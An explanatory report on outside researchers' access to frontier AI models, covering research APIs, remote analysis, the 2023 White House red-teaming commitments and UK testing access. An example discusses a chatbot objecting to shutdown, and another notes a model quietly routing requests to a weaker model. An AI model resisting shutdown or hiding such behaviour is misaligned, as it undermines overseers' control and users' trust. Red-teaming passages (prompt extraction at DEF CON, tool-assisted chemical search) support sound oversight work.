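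Interpretability researchers needed the most access. One said that at the current level of understanding "you'd need everything". But the interviewees agreed that their methods were immature, and one doubted that the methods could yet support confident claims about safety. Many of their experiments used toy models, some with a single layer, so lack of access to GPT-4's weights held the field back less in 2023 than one might expect. The interviewees thought this could change if the methods matured, because evaluators would then want to use them, for example to look for deception.

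### The research API

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API", either on top of the commercial one or as a separate service. It would have five features beyond ordinary prompting:

- information about which model the researcher is using, its size, its fine-tuning and its training data
- token probabilities, and a choice of methods for picking the next token
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out
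- fine-tuning, at least on examples, with an explanation of how it works
- families of related models that differ in only one respect, such as size

They left out any inspection or modification of a model's internals, which they considered too sensitive while the methods were still so new. That was reasonable for most of the research they had surveyed, but it doesn't suit the auditors ARC described, who wanted to simulate what a thief with the weights could do.

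A research API wouldn't support every kind of research. Alignment research often needs people to label data, or several models working together, and researchers can't study how initial training shapes a model if they only have the finished one. The developer would also have to pay for the service, defend it against hackers and deal with the legal risks of revealing training data.

Bucknall and Trager proposed tiers of access to the five features, with basic access for many people and the most sensitive access for a trusted few who had signed confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's research could decide who got what, or an outside organisation could act as an intermediary between developers and researchers. They admitted that somebody would have to decide what counts as research and who deserves trust, but they didn't try to do so themselves.

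Bucknall and Trager wanted developers to share facts about a model only with researchers who promised to keep them confidential, and they accepted that this could limit what those researchers published. A researcher might learn, for example, that a model had seen certain test questions in training, realise that its high score meant nothing, and be unable to tell readers why. The researcher would have enough information to interpret the result, but the agreement could prevent anyone else from challenging that interpretation, so two of the critics' five conditions conflict here.

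### An example: did human feedback cause the behaviour?

Suppose a chatbot often objects when users talk about shutting it down, and a researcher suspects that training on human feedback is the cause. One of Bucknall's interviewees mentioned a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which linked such training to a stronger tendency for models to say they don't want to be shut down.

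Sampling is enough to measure the behaviour. If the chatbot objects in 60 of 100 test conversations, the researcher knows how often it happens but not why. The model could have learned to object from science fiction during its initial training, for example.

Next, the researcher runs the same test on the model as it was before the human feedback. If that version objects in 20 of the 100 conversations, the later training seems to account for the difference. With token probabilities, the researcher could also compare how likely each version is to answer "yes" or "no", even if it wouldn't normally give either answer.

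This comparison works only if nothing else changed between the two versions, which outsiders often can't establish. In a 2023 paper, Jerry Wei and colleagues excluded GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the version OpenAI trained to follow instructions, from a comparison because they couldn't tell whether the two had started from the same base model or whether the extra training was the only difference.

Even if the comparison is sound, the model's objections to being shut down have two possible explanations. The people rating its answers may have rewarded the objections themselves, or they may have rewarded something else, such as sounding confident, and the objections appeared as a side effect. The interviewee found the second possibility much more worrying. To tell which happened, the researcher needs to read the feedback data, or at least search it.

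The most convincing test would be to repeat the human-feedback training on the earlier version, with every example about shutdown removed, and see whether the objections came back. The researcher would need money to pay the raters and access to fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which none of the three developers offered in August 2023.

None of these steps involves looking at the weights. A researcher with the released model's weights but no earlier version or training history would probably be less able to answer this question than one with API access to both versions.

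Researchers who guess how a model was trained can waste a lot of work. In 2022, a researcher writing as janus tried to explain why an OpenAI model kept giving nearly the same answers, and assumed that OpenAI had trained it on human feedback. After janus published the explanation, several credible sources told janus that OpenAI hadn't, which made the explanation irrelevant.

The same problem later arose with Claude 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for describing the stages of training, because it had named some techniques, including human feedback, but hadn't set out a clear sequence. Anthropic also didn't disclose the model's size or architecture, or name any outside body with direct access to the training data, saying this information was proprietary. Bommasani and colleagues reported that Google, OpenAI, xAI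 and three other companies scored zero for basic information about their models in 2025.

### Running an analysis remotely

Shevlane's idea of remote analysis comes from medical research, where scientists can analyse patients' records without reading them. An AI researcher writes a program and sends it to the developer, who runs it on the model and returns only the results.

Programs rarely work the first time, though, and it's hard to fix one that runs on something you can't see. OpenMined, a research community that builds privacy software, proposed a way round this in June 2023. The developer first gives the researcher mock data in the same format as the real material. The researcher writes the audit code and corrects it until it runs properly on the mock data. The developer then runs the code on the real model or dataset. Emma Bluemke and colleagues suggested something similar in 2023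 under the name "federated evaluations".

This could work well for training data. A researcher could submit the questions from a benchmark and get back only the number that appear in the training set. Nobody outside the company would read the data, and the developer would reveal little that could help a competitor. The researcher would still have to trust that the developer had run the code on the complete dataset.

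Weights are harder to protect. One of Bucknall's interviewees thought researchers could map which parts of a network matter for an answer without seeing any of the numbers. Another objected that a request to edit one part of a model would reveal the number and kind of its layers. Bucknall and Trager add that anyone with full access to a model's activations can approximate its weights "without significant difficulty". The developer must therefore limit what it sends back, and some research won't be possible within those limits.

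In spring 2026 Anthropic tested remote analysis on records of how people use Claude rather than on the model itself. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outsiders. Three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations. They wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation. A tool then sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. The Stanford group found that people were delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations.

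Anthropic's researchers normally refine their questions over several weeks, because a badly worded one can put conversations into misleading categories. The outside groups couldn't do this, since every new set of results needed a privacy review, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. But WildChat's users chat more casually and do more creative writing than Claude's, and some questions that had worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on the real data.

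The researchers were free to publish findings Anthropic disliked. The company kept the right to review their work for users' privacy, for details that would help people break its rules, for its own confidential information, and for accuracy. The right to review for accuracy could be broad, because nobody outside Anthropic can read the conversations to settle a disagreement. In each study Anthropic altered or removed categories covering less than 5 per cent of the conversations, mostly to hide how users had got round its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones. It found the pilot slow and expensive and hasn't yet decided how far to expand it.

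### What developers offered researchers in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI already had a programme for outside researchers in 2023 and reopened it to applications in February 2025. It gives them up to $1,000 of API credit, which they must spend within a year and can use on any publicly available model. OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with little money. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, staff review applications once every three months and successful applicants then wait four to six weeks, which is slow for research on a product that changes quickly.

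OpenAI's list of topics includes how its models work "mechanistically", the subject that Bucknall's interviewees said required the most access, but API credit doesn't let anyone look inside a model. Researchers must also follow the same usage policies as other customers. If OpenAI suspends an account because of safety research, the researcher can appeal, which is much less than the legal protection some researchers have asked for.

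Anthropic's equivalent, the External Researcher Access Program, gives free API credit for research on safety and alignment but doesn't provide unreleased or experimental models. Even the safety researchers whom Anthropic funds and mentors as fellows were to work mainly with open-source models and public APIs in 2026. Earlier, selected researchers had access to Claude from 2022, before it went on sale, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*.

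Both programmes make access cheaper, which helps the PhD student who couldn't afford enough prompts. They don't expand what researchers can access, so they don't help a researcher who needed an earlier version of the model or a description of its training.

Developers spend far more on scientists who use AI as a tool than on researchers who study the safety of the models. In July 2026 OpenAI launched a programme that is to give 100,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT's advanced features, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). It begins with 10,000 researchers at a limited number of universities. OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers* says the programme is meant to help with work such as testing hypotheses and preparing grant applications. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credit for a scientific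 project, while OpenAI gives up to $1,000 for a study of its models' safety.

Researchers in 2026 could still be unsure which model they were studying. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without notifying users when it happened. Anthropic had disclosed this in the long safety document released with the model, and it promised more transparency after AI researchers complained. An outsider who tested Fable 5's skill at AI research in its first days might have been measuring the weaker model.

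A few outsiders get more access than the public programmes offer. In *Model access for third-parties*, a forum discussion from mid-2026, one participant recalled that OpenAI had given out GPT-4's base model liberally, and that a Slack message was enough to get it. Others said such access had become harder to get. OpenAI let METR, an evaluator, test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before its release. Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no access to a version of Fable without the restrictions on AI research. Another participant said that people who study models still needed fine-tuning and access to internals, among other things, which Bucknall's interviewees had also requested three years earlier.

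Evaluators don't always disclose special access, so it is hard to say how common it is. A METR employee wrote in the same discussion that, as far as they knew, METR had not publicly stated its levels of access, except for models whose evaluations it had already published. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) tried to make such reporting more consistent. It sorts access by what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it and how much time they have, and links its levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Time was not one of Bucknall and Trager's categories, but it matters a lot to anyone who has to finish testing before a release date.

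## What did the White House commitments of July 2023 promise on external red-teaming, and were they kept?

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. The first was that outsiders would try to make their models fail. Structured access, by contrast, was still mostly an academic proposal.

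Most of the seven companies have since described some outside testing, but few have published enough for anyone to judge how thorough it was. The commitment is also worded so loosely that it's often hard to say what would break it.

### What the seven companies agreed to

Three of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* concern outside scrutiny.

- **Red-teaming (commitment 1).** The companies would build up a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" and bring in "independent domain experts" whenever they released a major new model that the commitments covered. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias.
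- **Bounties (commitment 4).** They would offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses, or add their AI systems to the bug bounties they already ran. (In a bug bounty, a company pays people who find security flaws and report them.)
- **Public reports (commitment 6).** They would publish a report on every significant new model within scope, covering its abilities, limits and safety tests.

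In the third commitment, however, the companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to restrict them to people whose jobs require access. A developer could cite this promise when refusing an outside tester who asks to examine the weights before release.

### Why GPT-4 was not covered

The commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one would have to surpass. GPT-4 was therefore not covered. Critics had been asking for evidence about it for four months, but the commitments did not require OpenAI to commission new tests of it or publish anything more.

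It isn't clear what "current" means here. If it means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and even cheap models now exceed it. If the threshold moves with the industry, a company in second place might never release a covered model, because its best new model would always fall slightly short of a rival's. The White House's examples refer to "currently released models", which slightly favours the first reading. But the text includes no measure of "overall more powerful" and doesn't specify who would apply one, so each company could decide for itself whether a model was covered.

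### What the text left open

The companies choose their own testers. The commitments do not define "independent", so an expert who is paid by the company and has signed a confidentiality agreement may qualify.

The commitments also don't specify what access testers should get. Testers might get an ordinary chat window, a version of the model without filters, or the chance to fine-tune it, for an afternoon or for three months. A company could keep the first commitment while giving testers far less access than ARC wanted for auditors.

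The companies also didn't promise that testers could publish their findings. The bounty commitment refers to "responsible disclosure", which usually means telling the company first and giving it time to fix the fault. The commitment doesn't include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith.

Finally, the companies didn't say what they would do with bad results. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien pointed this out soon after the announcement in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They wrote that it was natural to assume red-team findings would influence the decision to release a model, but that the companies hadn't committed to any process. The companies hadn't promised, for example, to brief senior staff on the findings before that decision.

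Ee and O'Brien also asked whether outside experts would test the version about to go on sale or an earlier one that might still change. Versions can differ greatly, as GPT-4's answers about prime numbers showed. The red-teaming commitment doesn't state that testing must come before release. That idea comes from the introduction, where the White House wrote of making products safe "before introducing them to the public".

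A company would probably have kept the first commitment by having a dozen paid experts test an unfinished model for a week, even if it then ignored their findings.

### Would the results be public?

In the introduction, the White House wrote that companies have a duty to test their systems, submit them to external testing, assess their risks and make "the results of those assessments public". That is close to what the critics of 2023 had wanted. But the introduction states the administration's principles, and the companies' commitments are in the numbered list below it.

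The list is more cautious. The companies' reports "should include" the safety evaluations they had conducted, but those on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The exception is reasonable, because a full account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help the next person do it. But each company decides what is responsible to disclose, and readers can't tell whether it withheld a result because the result was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

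The same sentence ends with "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Adversarial testing is more or less another name for red-teaming, and this part of the text has no exception for dangerous findings. But it covers only tests that inform a release decision, so a company that describes a test as research may not have to report it.

### The September version

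Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They agreed to a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

| | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More powerful than the industry's best | More powerful than the company's own best |
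| Risks to test for | Five areas | The same areas, "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" |
| Legal limits on red-teaming | None mentioned | Privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations |
| Differences between companies | None mentioned | Responsibilities depend on a company's role in developing AI |
| Introduction about a duty to publish results | Yes | No |

The new scope is better for most purposes. Few of the eight companies were likely to build the most powerful model in the world, so they would have had almost no obligations under the July wording. But under the new scope, a company can release a smaller, cheaper model than its best one and sell it to millions of people without having to red-team it.

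The phrase "where relevant" is also sensible, as there's little point in checking whether an image generator can copy itself to another computer. The reference to contractual obligations is more worrying, because a company writes many of its own contracts. Oddly, though, the limit applies to a sentence in which the companies say they understand that red-teaming is essential, and not to their promise to do it, which comes two sentences later.

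Everything about bounties and public reports stayed the same.

### The experts who tested GPT-4

OpenAI already used outside testers before the White House asked it to. In its technical report on GPT-4, the company wrote that it had engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. They began in August 2022, seven months before the release, and worked with early versions of the model and with versions that had some of the planned safeguards. (ARC's tests of whether GPT-4 could act on its own were part of the same effort.)

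One tester connected GPT-4 to programs that could search chemistry papers and suppliers' catalogues, and asked it to find compounds that were similar to a known drug and available to buy. The drug, a leukaemia treatment, was a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. GPT-4 found such compounds using these tools. OpenAI also used its experts' findings to train GPT-4, for example by collecting extra data to help it refuse requests for dangerous chemicals.

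The exercise helped OpenAI improve the model, but it is much less useful as evidence for anyone else. OpenAI picked the experts and chose which of their findings to publish. It never released the early versions they tested, so nobody can repeat the tests. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts had introduced bias, because they typically had advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also said that taking part did not mean endorsing the release.

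### The public exercise at DEF CON

Three weeks after the July announcement, members of the public tested eight language models at DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas. The White House had backed the exercise since May. The organisers counted 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations with the models over two and a half days. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

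Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and could choose from 21 challenges. In one, the model's hidden instructions contained a credit card number, and the participant had to get the model to reveal it. Others involved discrimination, bad advice, or false claims about politics.

The DEF CON exercise was much larger than OpenAI's but much less thorough. Participants had 50 minutes each and held about eight conversations on average. That is enough to show that ordinary people can trick a chatbot, which is useful, but not enough for a biologist to learn whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Participants had only black-box access, and the organisers didn't tell them which company's model they were using, so someone who found a serious fault couldn't warn other users of that product.

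### How researchers scored the companies

The most thorough check on the commitments came two years later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, which gave 480 questions. Two of the researchers answered each question separately. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

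They accepted only what a company had itself made public by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For questions about a particular model, they used the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI or Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45.

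OpenAI placed first, although it fell in the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025. It lost many points in the index on training data, compute and model size, which the White House never asked companies to disclose.

The average overstates the companies' performance because four of the 30 indicators concern watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, and companies whose flagship models produced neither sound nor images got all four points automatically. Without those indicators, the average falls to about 47 per cent.

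### Did outsiders test the models?

Wang and colleagues gave a point for external red-teaming to each company that held a structured exercise devoted to it and described what the outside experts did. Eight of the 16 companies got the point.

| Company | Point? | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Work with outside biosecurity experts; DEF CON |
| Google | Yes | Tests by a small set of independent groups; DEF CON |
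| Meta | Yes | Tests by outside experts; DEF CON |
| OpenAI | Yes | The OpenAI Red Teaming Network, a community of experts |
| Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI, Stability AI | Yes | DEF CON only |
| Adobe | No | Work with outside security researchers, including a bug bounty |
| Apple | No | Projects with internal and external participants, in little detail |
| IBM | No | Tests by an outside company, with no account of how they worked |
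| Inflection | No | A statement that it had commissioned outside experts |
| Microsoft | No | Plans for external testing, but no clear sign that it had happened |
| Salesforce | No | Two external exercises, in little detail |
| Amazon, Palantir | No | No relevant evidence |

Cohere, Nvidia, Stability AI and Scale AI earned the point only by taking part in the DEF CON exercise in August 2023. This is weak evidence that they kept their promise, because they didn't make it until September. The exercise also couldn't have covered the flagship models that the researchers scored for Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI, which all came out in 2024. Scale AI provided the platform, and its own models weren't among the eight tested.

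That leaves Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all July signatories, with public evidence that outside experts worked on their models. A more lenient reader could add Apple, IBM, Inflection and Salesforce, which each reported some external red-teaming without describing it properly. Amazon arguably belongs with them. Wang and colleagues recorded no evidence of external red-teaming there, but they noted under another indicator that the company had reported using "external red teaming mechanisms" and hadn't published the results. Between four and about a dozen companies kept this part of the promise, depending on how strict the reader is.

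The companies promised that outsiders would test every major release. Even the stricter count doesn't show that this happened, because the scores cover only one flagship model per company and some of the evidence is older than that model.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got a point for covering all the risks on the White House's list. Google fell short because its red-teaming didn't include the effects of tool use, and Meta fell short because the researchers found no tests of tool use or self-copying.

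### Did the companies publish what the testers found?

Five of the 16 companies got a point for reporting the results of adversarial testing: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Google described three kinds of external testing in its report on Gemini but did not give the results of any of them. Amazon, Apple and Meta also described their methods but not their results.

These are probably the most damaging scores in the study. The companies had promised public reports, so doing the work privately wasn't enough, and the exception for dangerous capabilities doesn't apply to this part of the sentence. Google and Meta might still argue that a particular model wasn't within scope or that the tests hadn't informed the decision to release it, but that wouldn't reassure anyone who wanted to know what the testers had found.

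Some of the other zero scores for reporting are harsher than the text of the commitments warrants. IBM published safety evaluations of its Granite 3.0 model but got no point for them because they didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The version of the commitments that IBM joined in September called for attention to such risks only where they were relevant to the model.

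### Why the score for bounties is misleading

The average for third-party reporting, the commitment about bounties, was 34 per cent. Wang and colleagues found this especially surprising, since a company that pays for bug reports has every reason to advertise that it does.

The figure depends on how the commitment was divided into indicators. One indicator was whether the company had set up a new bounty, contest or prize, and another was whether it had added AI systems to an existing bug bounty. But the White House text joins these with "or", so a company could keep its promise by doing either. Google, for example, scored 50 per cent for adding attacks on generative AI to its existing programme, although that was enough to keep its promise.

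If either kind of bounty is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept this commitment. They are the seven July signatories and Adobe, which signed later.

A bounty provides limited scrutiny because the company decides which faults qualify for payment. Wang and colleagues cite research by Shayne Longpre and others, who found that companies' rules on AI bounties and on protection for outside researchers were unclear and uneven. A researcher who fears legal action may not report a fault.

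### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one to publish reports, required a company to tell the public what it had done. Microsoft could have hired 30 outside experts to attack its models, told nobody, and got the same zero as a company that had hired none.

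Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. For example, a detailed account of how a developer protects its weights would help a thief, which may partly explain why 11 companies scored zero for weight security. Salesforce had a less obvious reason not to describe its two external exercises. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had publicly met almost every indicator, so the others could probably have revealed more without harm.

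A point isn't proof either, because the researchers relied on companies' own statements and didn't interview testers or see their reports. They could confirm that Google says independent groups tested Gemini, for example, but not that the testing happened. They acknowledge that this method also lets companies influence their scores by choosing what to publish.

They also disagreed with some of the companies' accounts of their own conduct. Meta claimed to have fulfilled the commitment to share information with other companies and governments by publishing documents about its models for anyone to read. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty without saying that it covered AI systems.

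It's harder still to say whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI had recruited its GPT-4 testers nearly a year before the announcement, and the plans for DEF CON were public by May. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report, six months after making a promise like this, what they had done and whether they would have done it anyway. The White House could have asked for such a report in July 2023, when it had the companies' attention, but it created no mechanism to monitor the commitments.

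### From outside experts to government testers

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got a point for sharing information with the government, because of agreements they had signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agreements give the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. They settled who does the testing and when, which the July text had left open.

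The institute and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release and published their findings in late 2024. The agreements were voluntary, and the 14 signatories of the White House commitments other than Anthropic and OpenAI had no such agreements by the end of that year. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the government. The administration also renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The 2023 commitments survived because they were promises by companies rather than part of the order.

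President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the federal government early access to certain models. The government could have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may get the model later than these partners.

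The order differs from the 2023 commitments in almost every way that matters for outside scrutiny. It covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify with the help of a classified benchmark. A model dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would apparently not qualify. The testers work for the government or with its approval, and their access can be subject to nondisclosure rules. The order contains nothing like the 2023 promise to publish test results.

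Officials finished the framework in August but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether developers could also share those models with foreign governments. While it stays secret, outsiders can't compare companies' conduct with it, as Wang and colleagues did with the 2023 commitments, which were public, however vague.

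It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence for new models, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called it a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". It cited the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable that June and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which OpenAI appeared to be limiting to a small set of American companies at the government's request. These cases show that the government can stop a release, but the public hasn't seen its testers' evidence, so it isn't clear whether they found anything wrong.

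### The proposals for binding rules

In 2023 the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations were still asking for binding rules in a letter to the Senate's leaders. They welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency but objected that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted independent audits that companies couldn't refuse, and they wanted models examined before internal use as well as before release. The 2023 commitments on red-teaming and reporting covered only public releases.

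In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main proposals before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
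- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
- The **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Trahan first introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican. That version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would have made two of the voluntary 2023 promises something like legal duties, with audits instead of red-teaming.

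The administration is also moving towards audits. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The developers will hire the auditors themselves, as they did their red teams.

None of the three bills had become law by early December. The companies said in 2023 that they intended to keep their July commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so the commitments still nominally apply.

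## What access did developers pledge to the UK government in 2023, and what did it receive?

In June 2023, the British prime minister said that three AI companies had promised Britain access to their models, more than five weeks before the White House announced its commitments. British officials wanted to test the models themselves instead of relying on experts the companies chose. They have since tested several important models before release and published some of the results. But neither the government nor the companies published the terms of the access, and this later led to a dispute about whether the companies had kept their promise.

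### "Early or priority access"

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). On 12 June, in his speech opening the London Tech Week conference, he announced that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). He said this would help to build better evaluations and to understand the systems' opportunities and risks.

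"Early access" suggests that the government would get a model before the public did, but "priority access" needn't mean that. OpenAI still had a waitlist for the GPT-4 API in June 2023, so it could have given the government priority access by moving it to the front of the queue. Because Sunak joined the two phrases with "or", a company could arguably keep the promise without showing the government an unreleased model.

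Sunak also didn't say which models the pledge covered. It could have covered every new model, only the most capable ones, or models already on sale. He didn't say what kind of access the government would get, either. This might have been the same black-box access as a paying customer, a version without safety filters, or the weights.

Rishi Sunak did not say who would receive the access. The New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023) described the recipients as "UK researchers" and predicted that some of the work would go to British universities. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) described the government as the recipient and said it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

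TechMonitor, which first published the New Statesman's article, asked all three companies how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying that it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to "collaborating with this effort and others like it". The reply didn't mention access, so the main public evidence for the June pledge is Sunak's own description of it.

### The Taskforce

The models were meant for a new government team with a budget of £100 million. The government first called it the Foundation Model Taskforce and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

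Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had invested in AI companies, became chair of the UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023).

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that "a neutral third party" had to develop the tests for dangerous abilities, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". Hogarth explained the argument five days later to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a document summarising its safety tests and explaining why the company thought the model was fit for release. Hogarth considered this an earnest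 effort, but thought it was "not a tenable situation" for the makers of such powerful technology to keep assessing themselves.

The government could hardly have assessed the models itself when Sunak gave his speech. Its science and technology department employed one frontier AI specialist, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. By mid-September the Taskforce had ten people with experience in the field, although Hogarth told the committee that private companies were offering such people ten times the pay. The research team had tripled by the end of October, according to Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023).

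The Taskforce also drew expertise from outside organisations, starting with a handful of partners and reaching 11 by the end of October. One was ARC Evals, the project that had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and later became METR. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on cyberattacks, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, helped to develop tests of social effects. The Taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

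Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth replied that the team was only 11 weeks old and had put national security first because the risks there seemed urgent. He said Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor on the board, could speak for ordinary users.

The Taskforce was independent in the sense that the government paid its staff. But some of its advisers and partners had worked for the companies whose models it would test. Paul Christiano, another member of the board, had run a research team at OpenAI, and Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had led OpenAI's safety evaluation of Codex. Such ties would have been hard to avoid, since few people knew how to test these models. A bigger weakness was that the Taskforce couldn't test an unreleased model unless its developer agreed.

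### The autumn negotiations

The September progress report described the June pledge in stronger words than Sunak had used. It said the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that the Taskforce's researchers would not be "constrained in their ability to work on model evaluations". The Taskforce was also arranging computing power for fine-tuning and interpretability research, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the companies had promised more than API access.

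At the end of September 2023, the Financial Times reported that UK officials were still negotiating with the developers over how far they could look inside the models. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* summarised that report and noted that the two sides hadn't settled the extent or technical details of the access in June. The companies worried about leaks of commercial secrets and about cyberattacks. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023) pointed out that they also had no legal duty to share anything.

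The negotiators discussed sharing the weights. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted by Information Age, said this would have "significant security implications" and that the company was exploring whether API access would satisfy everyone. Someone involved in the talks said the companies were "not being obstructive" and had "no button" they could press to provide deep access.

Anthropic had a point about security, because every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another place to attack. A developer can also give testers a less restricted API than customers get, with safety filters switched off or fine-tuning allowed. But an API alone wouldn't have supported much of the interpretability research the Taskforce had in mind.

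### The plan agreed at Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ten countries, the European Union and most of the leading AI companies took part in a session on testing. The companies included the three from the June pledge, along with Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI.

The formal outcome was a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* summarised it. Sunak gave his account in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and a week later ministers reported to both houses in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). These four texts describe the companies' role quite differently.

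| Text | What the companies had agreed to |
|---|---|
| Chair's statement, 2 November | They "recognised the importance" of collaborating with governments on testing the next generation of models |
| Press release at the end of the summit | A plan to test models before and after release, with a role for governments |
| Sunak's speech, 2 November | A "landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before release, and deeper access for Britain |
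| Statement to Parliament, 9 November | "Commitments" to work with the new institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing" |

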